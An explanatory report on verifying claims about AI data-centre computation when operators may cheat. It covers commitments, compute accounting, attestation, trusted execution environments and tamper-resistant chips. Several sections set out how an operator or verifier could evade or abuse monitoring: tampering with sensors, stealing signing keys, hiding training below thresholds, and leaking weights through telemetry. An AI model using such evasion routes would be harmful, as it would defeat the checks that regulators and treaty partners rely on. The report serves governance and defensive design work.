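# Monitoring AI computation and behaviour when the operator may cheat: verifiability, overhead and confidentiality

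## What has to be checked, and why the three aims conflict

AI verification means checking claims that the owner of an AI system makes about it when the checker has reason not to take the owner's word. *Verification of Frontier AI* (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025) defines verification in general terms as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". It says that claims about the most capable AI systems may concern how a developer trained a system, which safety tests the developer ran and with what results, what people use the system for, and how much computing power supports it. The Board also says that checking must not compromise the system's security or the owner's proprietary information, a condition that creates most of the difficulty.

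A company might tell a regulator that the machines in its data centre are used only to serve a model the regulator has approved. The company is the *operator*, the party that owns and runs the hardware and makes claims about it. The regulator is the *verifier*, which has to decide whether to believe those claims. The operator will not show the verifier the model, which was expensive to make, or its customers' messages, which it has promised to keep private. The verifier also cannot rely on the operator's logs or dashboards, because the operator controls them.

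The data centre holds accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications and additions at once. They are usually called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Fast cables join thousands of them into a *cluster* that can work on a single job. The model is a large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the function does, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During *training*, the cluster sets the weights by running the model over a huge body of data and adjusting them slightly after each batch. *Inference* means using the finished model. Text enters and leaves the model as *tokens*, fragments about the length of a short word. For each new token, the GPUs carry out a *forward pass*, one run through the model's layers that produces a probability for every possible next token.

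Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 200 billion FLOP to produce each token. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token, because the cluster must also calculate how to change each weight.

If the operator has 200,000 GPUs and each produces 2,000 tokens a second, the facility produces 400 million tokens a second, or about 35 trillion a day. The operator claims both that the outputs it declares come from the approved model and that the GPUs are doing nothing else, such as training a new model that never appears in the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the whole problem the same way, into checks on declared uses of computing power and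 checks for undeclared ones.

### Who wants such checks

Auditors face almost the same problem as in the example. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute test models for developers, but a test result holds only for the version they tested. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version is running looks feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers want protection against insiders who might tamper with a deployed model.

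Export-control authorities used to ask mainly where a chip was, but now they also ask who receives its computing power. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described a US Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, under which a data centre abroad can need a licence if it starts using covered chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Counting the chips in the data centre will not show whether it is doing so. The Chip Security Act deals with location. Its March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of illegal diversion. The act was not yet law in early December, but congressional leaders had approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill,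 according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland).

States considering agreements with each other want the option of verification more than a working system. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compared the states' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from a limit but neither can accept one without seeing whether the other keeps it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China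 Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Some researchers want to go further. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese authors, examined how governance goals could become concrete, checkable claims.

Pressure also comes from inside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate change of pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The Center for AI Safety, in *AISN #78*, explained that those tools include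 verification because no company or country will hold back unless it can verify that the others are holding back too. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter with a similar request, addressed directly to the laboratories, for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties can verify.

### Fixing the records before anyone looks

If a verifier asks on Friday about what happened on Monday, the operator has had four days to alter the records. Cryptographic hashes solve this problem with little computation. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character of the file gives a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two different files with the same string.

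If the operator sends the verifier the hash of Monday's records on Monday night, it has therefore made a *commitment*. The hash reveals nothing readable, but if the operator later changes the records, the verifier will notice when it sees them. If a record is short or predictable, the verifier could hash guess after guess until one matched. To prevent this, the operator combines the record *x* with a long random number *r* and sends *c* = H(*r*, *x*), where H is the hash function. To open the commitment later, the operator discloses *x* and *r*, and the verifier recomputes *c*.

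The operator can also prove that one record belongs to a committed set without disclosing the other records. To do this, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. For a set of a billion records, the operator shows the record and about 30 hashes along its path through the tree, and those hashes total less than a kilobyte.

In the example, a check could run as follows:

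1. On approval, the operator commits to the model's weights.
2. Every hour it commits to its *declared workload*, that is, the computation it says it ran, in enough detail for someone to check.
3. The verifier then picks some of the records at random.
4. The operator opens those records inside an isolated set of computers, which runs them again with the committed weights (a *replay*) and releases only a verdict.

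The operator must not know in advance which records will be checked, because it could then keep those accurate and falsify the rest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argued for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took, and said that these records need not stay with the developer alone.

A commitment shows only that the records have not changed since the operator committed to them. The operator can still commit to false records, and work it never recorded leaves no hash. The verifier therefore needs other evidence of what the machines did, such as a chip's signed report on the software it is running (*attestation*), a copy of the network traffic or a power reading.

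### Three quantities to measure

Baker and colleagues judged verification methods on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of set-up and cost. Three measures cover most of the trade-offs a designer faces.

Harack and colleagues define *verifiability* as the extent to which states can determine whether other states comply. To compare two designs, one needs to know how likely each check is to raise an alarm if a stated violation takes place over a stated period, and how likely it is to raise one against an honest operator. The detection rate alone is not enough, because a check that always raises an alarm would detect every violation.

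False alarms are a practical worry because honest replays do not always match. GPUs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and the difference occasionally changes a token. A comparison that wrongly flagged just one honest token in a billion would produce about 35,000 false alarms a day if applied to the full output of the example facility.

*Overhead* is the money, speed, storage or operating time that the operator loses to monitoring. The natural unit is a percentage of the unmonitored facility's cost or capacity. If a method slows every GPU by 2%, this operator loses the work of 4,000 GPUs.

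Confidentiality is harder to put a number on. The usual measure is *leakage*, the information that the verifier gains beyond the agreed result, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A hostile verifier might rig its test so that the verdict carries a secret out with it. But a daily pass or fail can carry at most 365 bits a year, while a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion. Baker and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they argued that an operator can tolerate tests it is not allowed to read, provided that very little comes out of them. (The verifier has secrets of its own: an operator that knew the tests could find ways to pass them while still breaking the rule.)

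A single bit can still do damage if it answers a sensitive question, such as whether a certain ministry is a customer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that even basic facts such as a facility's location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. A limit on bits therefore has to be combined with a limit on what the test may measure. Baker and colleagues suggested that an agreed program could let the verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights.

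### How each aim gets in the way of the others

Full logs are the simplest way to check an operator thoroughly. If the operator handed over every prompt, every output and the weights, the verifier could test almost any statement about the declared work, but it would also have a copy of the model and every customer's private correspondence. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring which clusters a company owns, which is of limited direct use to a rival, and declaring how it uses them, which reveals the weights and algorithms that are the core of what an AI company has to protect.

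Encryption protects confidentiality but makes verification harder. If the operator encrypts everything that passes between its servers, a verifier who copies the traffic learns nothing about the customers or the weights, but cannot distinguish the approved model from a forbidden one, because both produce what looks like random data. Only the amount and timing of the traffic remain visible.

The verifier could instead rerun every declared request on machines that it trusts. Apart from the honest mismatches, this would expose any output that the approved model did not produce. But it would take as much computing as the original work, doubling the bill by requiring another 200,000 GPUs, and would still miss anything the operator did not declare. Rerunning one request in a hundred would need only about 2,000 GPUs, but a single forbidden request would then have a 99% chance of escaping detection.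 Sampling is therefore useful against repeated violations but a poor defence against a violation that is serious even if it happens only once.

More advanced methods change which aim suffers. A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it offers both strong checking and strong secrecy, but its overhead is high. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, computing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, although researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years. Power sensors, at the other extreme, give a noisy, coarse picture of what a data centre is doing, which limits both what a verifier can conclude and what it can steal.

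The easiest way to reduce the conflict between the three aims is to verify fewer claims. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo proposed that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims open to outside checks and withhold everything else, including weights, customer data and unrelated infrastructure details. Amodo builds such systems and has an interest in the answer, but its reasoning holds anyway, because a verifier that only has to check whether one approved model produced certain outputs doesn't need the training data.

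How far engineering can ease the rest is in dispute. Harack and colleagues thought a few years of intense work would probably make rules on data-centre computation verifiable at scale, even for very sensitive uses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates for building such checks into the hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

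## Stating the claim, the adversary and the limits

Nobody can check the rule "Deploy only models that have passed a safety test" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which machines it covers, for how long, or what counts as passing. For the inference data centre in the example, a checkable version might read: between 1 and 31 March, every token that left this building came from a model whose weights match a hash on the agreed list, and at most 0.1% of the GPUs' capacity went to anything else. For each part of that claim, the parties can name evidence that would show it to be false.

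Some rules lose more than others when restated in technical terms. Baker and colleagues restated nine hypothetical rules as properties of models, data or code. A duty to reduce risks in deployment could become a requirement to filter certain inputs and run checks on outputs. A limit on military AI became weaker, because the parties could restrict the use of weapons data in large models, but a military may need only a small specialised model. A verifier can only confirm compliance with the rule as written, and Baker and colleagues warn that parties can fully comply with a technical rule, such as a ceiling on training operations, without achieving its policy purpose.

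Most proposals rest on one of four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Evidence the verifier needs | A violation it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute: no training run exceeded an agreed number of FLOP | A count of the chips and a record that accounts for their working hours | A dangerous model trained below the limit |
| Training or inference: these GPUs only served finished models | Traffic between chips, power draw or memory contents that differ between the two kinds of work | A forbidden model serving customers |
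| Which model ran: every output came from an approved model | Committed weights, recorded inputs and outputs, and a replay that links them | An approved model put to a forbidden use |
| What it was used for: no output served a banned purpose | The text of prompts and outputs, and a way of judging it | A harmful request that looks innocent |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined a limit on total training compute, partly because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to the risk. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. In the example, each of the 200,000 GPUs produces 2,000 tokens a second at 200 billion FLOP per token, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. If training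 ran at the same rate, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million GPU-hours. The GPUs supply 432 million GPU-hours in 90 days, so the operator must account for 84% of them to rule out a run within that period. To rule out a run spread over a year, it must account for 96% of the year's GPU-hours.

A verifier can need less information to tell training from inference. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, while chips that serve a finished model can send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings and similar measurements would separate the two reliably if a state tried to disguise its work. They preferred to cap the bandwidth between groups of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for text but too little for training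 updates. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested the idea on AI accelerators and found that such caps affect training and inference differently. The verifier doesn't have to read anything, but it also doesn't learn which model the chips are serving.

Identifying the model and judging its use both require records of individual outputs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that comparing a model with an approved list is mechanical, whereas deciding whether outputs are evidence of banned use takes judgement. He considers secret misuse of an approved model the hardest violation to catch. He argues that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models and hidden training, provided it checks the recorded traffic by rerunning the work.

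### Accurate declarations and complete ones

An operator can lie about the work it declares, or it can leave work out. Baker and colleagues, who adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, break the problem into four checks:

- **Accuracy:** the operator really did the work it declared.
- **Compliance:** the declared work obeys the rule.
- **Unrecorded work:** the known clusters did nothing else on a large scale.
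- **Hidden sites:** the operator has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

If all four hold, every large-scale use of the operator's chips complies with the rule. Accuracy and compliance need separate checks because an accurate declaration can describe a violation. For example, an operator might openly list a deployment that lacked the required approval and hope nobody notices.

The verifier can settle the first two checks with the declared records. To detect unrecorded work, it needs an independent total to compare with those records, such as the power the chips drew. To find hidden sites, it needs evidence from outside the data centre, such as data on chip sales.

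The system is only about as good as its weakest check, since an operator planning a violation will choose the route least likely to be caught. If three checks each detect a violation 99% of the time and the search for hidden sites detects one 30% of the time, the system's detection rate is roughly 30%. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could also split a violation between unrecorded work at a known site and a hidden cluster, keeping each part below the threshold. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

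Individual designs usually cover only part of the monitoring problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for instance, describes a way to record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence for checking accuracy and compliance. It does not determine which workloads are compliant. It also does not cover hidden computing resources, so anyone relying on such a design would need a separate way to address them.

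### Two parties that may both cheat

Cankaya assumes the hardest case on both sides. The operator is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. It has the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world and wants to break the rules unnoticed. The verifier is another such alliance, which wants the operator's weights, code and training data. In an agreement between two states, each would be the operator of its own systems and the verifier of the other's.

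An operator of this kind could try to route work around the sensors, tamper with them, or replace hardware during construction or maintenance. It could also build a replica of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret, and attempt only the attacks that work reliably. A hostile verifier would have its own equipment inside the building, close to the secrets. It might try to send data out over the equipment's reporting line, through physical signals that escape the building, or with the help of corrupted inspectors.

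Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the distribution of impurities in its silicon, without adding a component or changing the layout, so inspecting the other side's chips is not enough to rule out sabotage. Cankaya therefore treats every chip that the relying party did not make domestically as untrusted, even after inspection. He relies on guards, cameras and random inspections, which have to establish who enters the building and how the cables run, but not what happens inside a processor.

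A verifier can learn secrets even without cheating. According to a War on the Rocks essay on the lessons of arms control, a series of routine compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Better analysis tools may later extract more from the same stored reports. An operator therefore has to consider everything it will release over the life of an agreement, not just whether each report looks harmless.

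Most monitoring will face opponents weaker than a state. A company under a national regulator does not have a state's intelligence service behind it, and it can take the regulator to court over a leak. A designer should state which case applies, because defending against states requires guards, duplicate hardware and separate supply chains that a domestic audit may not need.

### When the risk of being caught deters

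Even a state may refrain from cheating if it expects to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formalised this idea for secure computation, in which parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result from private data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that the parties follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can, or that they may break it in any way. The first assumption gives weak protection, and protocols built on the second were often too slow to use. The paper proposed an intermediate *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

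Their definition includes a *deterrence factor* ε, a number between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability *q*, the honest parties must catch the cheating with probability at least ε × *q*. In their protocol for two parties, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. With three copies, and each private input split into three shares, ε is one half; with ten of each, it is about 0.9. The protocol offers a good chance of detection instead of a guarantee, so some cheating would succeed, but this made it much more efficient than the alternatives available then for all but very small calculations.

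Cankaya applies the same reasoning to AI monitoring. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. Suppose that hidden work would earn an operator $100 million and that getting caught would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost business. Any detection probability above 10% then makes cheating a losing bet. At 20% the expected penalty is $200 million, twice the gain. An operator that has to break the rule many times also runs the risk each time, which is why checking a random sample can be enough.

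The same penalty may be too small if the gain is decisive. If a secret model were worth $20 billion to the operator, the penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the operator also lost the gain when caught, the penalty could deter it, but only if *p* exceeded 95%. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition includes this loss, since a cheater who is caught learns nothing. Taking away the gain is harder in AI because a state that has finished training a model can keep a copy of the weights, so detection has to come during training. The War on the Rocks essay raises the more basic difficulty that a country expecting a durable and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

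Penalties can also fail to deter if the operator doubts that they will be imposed. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees and even military attacks as possible responses, all of which also hurt the country that imposes them. If an operator believes there is only a 1 in 20 chance that others will impose the $1 billion penalty, its expected penalty is $50 million even if detection is certain, which is half the gain. An operator that can plausibly blame a mismatch on a malfunction has even less to fear, so the handling of false alarms affects deterrence. The covert-adversary model therefore suits repeated violations with a moderate gain, such as a company serving an unapproved model to save money. For a single violation that could shift the balance of power between states, the verifier needs early detection or physical limits that stop the work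 from succeeding.

### Limits on cost, time and new weaknesses

The parties should settle what monitoring may cost them before anyone has a stake in a particular sensor. Cankaya sets three targets:

- **Cost:** below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.
- **Time:** installation on existing AI hardware within weeks or months, using technology that manufacturers can already supply.
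- **Security:** no significant new risk to the operator's data, with protection at least as strong as the data centre's own.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) sets a tighter ceiling of 5%, again ideally 1%. It cites an estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, which it compares with a 200,000-GPU data centre. On that basis, 10% would be $930 million and 1% would be $93 million. The percentages reflect what Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept, not a survey or negotiation, and he adds that paying far more would be sensible if it averted a catastrophe. They also leave out operating overhead such as slower GPUs, so the ceiling should cover total overhead.

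The time limit rules out waiting for new AI chips, which take years to arrive. It is also far shorter than the few years Harack and colleagues allowed for a scheme with purpose-built hardware and a jointly verified data centre. This is partly because Cankaya's figure is a target for installing a finished design, and his design still has unfinished parts, such as a hard-wired device to remove hidden signals from network traffic, which nobody has built yet.

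### How detailed the evidence has to be

Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every forward pass. He argues that totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of computing devoted to inference, are little help in judging whether an operator ran only approved models or avoided banned uses. Detailed records can also be used to check compliance with rules written later. The verifier can re-examine old records with better software, so an operator tempted to cheat would have to fool future tests as well as current ones. The verifier would rerun only a random sample of the computation, but the operator would have to keep all the records available. Cankaya asks whether this is "trying too much".

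Baker and colleagues set a coarser goal, looking at activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, roughly the scale at which companies develop the most capable models. Checking smaller activities would require more precise methods and could bring inspectors into modest computing clusters and even consumers' machines. They see some merit in a limit that keeps governments out of small-scale computing, but concede its main weakness, that a capable model may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. Link caps and compute accounting fit this approach and can be used without reading the operator's records.

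Much of the disagreement arises because the parties have different rules in mind. A verifier can do little to detect fraud or covert influence campaigns without customers' messages, but doesn't need them to check a ceiling on training compute. The parties still disagree about whether to build the detailed system before any rule requires it. Building it early would save time if the rules changed, but the operator would have to keep a large store of sensitive material that might never be needed.

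### What a tolerated percentage permits

The example facility of 200,000 GPUs shows why the level of detail depends on the harm. If a monitoring system left only 0.1% of this facility unexplained, that would still be the output of 200 GPUs. At the assumed rate of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, they would produce 400,000 tokens a second, or about 35 billion a day. That rate is realistic, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose figures Cankaya uses in his note on network taps, reported about 14,800 output tokens a second for a server with eight GPUs, or 1,850 per GPU.

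This hardly matters for a ceiling on training, since 200 GPUs would need about 40 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But it matters a great deal for a ban on covert influence campaigns, because the same GPUs could write almost 350 million messages a day at 100 tokens each.

The parties should therefore start with the smallest violation that would do serious harm and calculate what percentage of the facility's computing capacity it would use. A forbidden training run completed within a year would use about 4%. A campaign of one million messages a day would use little more than half of one GPU, or about 0.0003%. Baker and colleagues expect small deployments to fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors, so a rule against them needs evidence about individual outputs.

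Negotiators can use calculations like these to work out what a tolerance permits, but not to decide how much risk they should accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban required. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

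The positions had already moved a long way. In 1960, according to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union proposed three. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev reopened the subject in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, but would allow two or three at most. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many they needed. By April 1963, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, Washington and London were believed to have suggested 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year.

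The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Governments that could not agree on a tolerance for AI could likewise narrow their agreement. For instance, they could keep a ceiling on large training runs and drop the rules on use that require access to individual outputs.

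## Using the chip's own reports

The GPUs in a data centre already measure much of what a verifier wants to know. While running, Nvidia's H100 records floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic on its links to other GPUs and to the rest of the server, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of hardware proposals. Operators use such readings to find faults. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software gathers utilisation, memory bandwidth, link performance, temperature and driver versions from many sites onto one dashboard.

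In the example facility, if the chips' counters could be trusted, the verifier could compare the total computation with the operator's declarations without seeing any prompts. The declared output of 400 million tokens a second, at 200 billion FLOP each, comes to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. If the counters recorded 4% more than that over a year, the excess could include a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The parties would have to allow for ordinary discrepancies, since reading prompts also takes FLOP and servers sometimes repeat failed requests.

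The operator controls everything between the counter and the verifier, so it could change a reading before it leaves the machine or omit some GPUs from the list. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest form of on-chip metering and the least secure against cheating, and suggests them for domestic regulation where providers cooperate.

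Detailed telemetry also creates a confidentiality risk. If each of the 200,000 GPUs reported five one-byte readings a second, the facility would send out about 86 gigabytes a day. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so if sabotaged hardware could control the readings, the reports could carry out the whole model in about 23 days. An hourly total for the building would take only a few bytes and be just as useful for comparison with declared work.

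Software can also try to infer from such signals what kind of job a cluster is running. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using power, network traffic, processor utilisation and memory bandwidth. That figure applies to cooperative users; the survey found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a job is spread across several providers, and some training methods produce much less of the traffic that classifiers look for. The widely separated machines used to train the model INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An accuracy of 95% might be good enough for a regulator looking for companies that forgot to report a large training run, but it is little guide to how often a determined cheat would escape.

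### How attestation works

A signature made inside the chip stops the operator's software from altering a report unnoticed. The chip signs the report with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Any change to the report invalidates the signature, and if the private key never leaves the chip, the software can't sign the altered version itself.

Attestation uses such a signature to show which software a machine loaded. The procedure, whose main parts Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes for current processors, usually runs as follows:

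1. During manufacture, the maker places a unique secret key in the chip and certifies the signing key that belongs to it.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record, the *measurement*.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the measurement and sends back the result.
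5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the value it expects for approved software.

If *m* is the measurement so far and *s* is the next piece of software to load, the chip replaces *m* with H(*m*, H(*s*)), where H is a hash function. Software that loads later can add to the measurement but cannot remove what is already there. The random number prevents the operator from saving a good reply and sending it again later.

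An attestation reveals very little. If the approved list contains eight software versions, the verifier learns from the measurement which of the eight is running, which is at most 3 bits of information.

The measurement identifies a program, but somebody has to examine the program to know what it does. As Gloria Z points out, a chip can guarantee that code is running unaltered whether that code protects users' data or stores all of it. To support the claim that every output came from an approved model, the software would have to hash the weights, compare the hash with the agreed list and refuse to load anything else. To confirm that it does, the verifier would need access to source code that the operator may want to keep secret, and would have to repeat the examination after every update. The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if an intruder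 later exploits a flaw in the approved software.

### Protected areas on CPUs and GPUs

Attestation would be of little use if the operator could interfere with the program once it was running, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent. The processor either isolates the program's memory or encrypts data before it leaves the chip, using keys that no software can read. The operator still provides the memory and disk space but sees only encrypted data and the pattern of when and where the program reads and writes.

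These environments first appeared on CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors that run a server and send work to its GPUs. Intel's early version, SGX, protected a single program with limited memory, and developers had to write software specially for it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can run ordinary software because they protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Google, Microsoft and Tencent offer these protected virtual machines in their clouds.

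Nvidia brought the idea to AI chips with the H100, which has its own key, checks its firmware when it starts and signs a report that the CPU's protected environment can verify. The CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other, and a verifier can request reports from both at once.

Some companies already build products this way. Gloria Z discusses published designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil in which the user's device checks an attestation before sending private data to a server. An auditor would do almost the same check. Gloria Z therefore hopes that verification can use infrastructure that companies are building anyway to profit from customers' demand for privacy.

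Large models make this harder because a frontier model usually needs the memory of many GPUs, so many protected areas have to work together. Ansari, drawing on an earlier paper, says GPU protection covers only one GPU at a time, with wider support planned for Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia has since released its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a designer should check whether this limit applies to the generation they use.

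The overhead depends heavily on how much data enters or leaves a protected area, because every byte takes time to encrypt. A GPU that produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, sends out 8 kilobytes of text a second, which takes very little time to encrypt. GPUs that run one model together exchange far more data with each other. A slowdown measured with a small model on one GPU is therefore a poor guide to a large model spread over many, and the operator should measure the slowdown on its own workload. Even so, Gloria Z considers protected hardware more practical for private inference than encryption schemes that compute directly on encrypted data.

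### When the operator holds the machine

Nvidia designed the H100's protection for clouds in which several customers share hardware that none of them can physically access. In AI verification, however, the potential cheat owns the hardware and may keep it for years. Ansari quotes a RAND report saying that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Suppliers of protected environments generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

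The history of SGX is another reason for caution, because researchers repeatedly broke its protection, either by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation or by causing the processor to make errors. Vendors can fix some flaws with updates, but an operator that keeps a machine can look for flaws in private and has no reason to report them.

The most damaging result would be the theft of a signing key. Whoever has the key can sign a report for software that the chip is not running, and the verifier's check will still succeed. The maker can withdraw the key's certificate, but only if it knows about the theft. The reliability of an attestation from an operator's machine therefore also depends on physical safeguards, such as seals, cameras and random removal of chips for examination.

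The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, which signed firmware and a secure start-up process can largely stop. Well-funded non-state groups could attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States could dismantle and alter individual chips in specialised laboratories, but would find it hard to do this to thousands. Ansari concludes that tampering must cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, while tampering by a state must leave traces that an inspector can find.

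Tamper-resistant chips could make a large secret training run much harder without doing much to prevent a small secret deployment. A year-long forbidden training run would occupy about 8,000 of the example facility's GPUs, which would be very hard to alter one by one, whereas a covert influence campaign could run on a single GPU.

### Chips designed for verification

A new chip could make cheating harder than existing ones do. The best-known proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, developed by James Petrie and colleagues. Ansari explains that it adds a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It sits inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

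The guarantee processor could count operations, hash the training data and sign a record of both. By accounting for all of a chip's work, it could also support a negative claim, such as that the chip did no training in March. Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can examine its logic. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Strong physical security could take several years. Ansari also found no published estimate of how much passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down. The slowdown could be a serious problem for GPUs that exchange data constantly.

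Petrie has also proposed putting thousands of small security blocks into the AI chip itself. Each block would disable a necessary part of the chip unless it received a valid, signed licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Having many blocks provides redundancy. Ansari doubts that the blocks can be so small. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attack takes extra space, which the published design mostly leaves out.

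Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms and rates each by how ready it is for use. Some appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by software, chip registers, attestation on existing commercial chips |
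| Needs research and development | Secure operation counters, attestation of AI workloads, FlexHEG, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, limits on links built into chips |

The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so the ratings summarise expert opinion and are not test results. One estimate in the survey is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, the chips would reach widespread use between late 2031 and 2034.

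The delay matters because governments can require new chip features most easily while TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the most advanced processors. China is investing heavily in its own production, which may remove that leverage before the new chips are ready. The GPUs already installed in the example facility would also lack the new features.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

The case for building these chips is that no other sensor is as close to the computation. A secure processor could confirm a detailed claim and release only a short signed answer, so the operator would not have to hand over its weights or its customers' messages. Cankaya objects that rival states could never both trust such a complex device, since inspectors may miss sabotage by its manufacturer.

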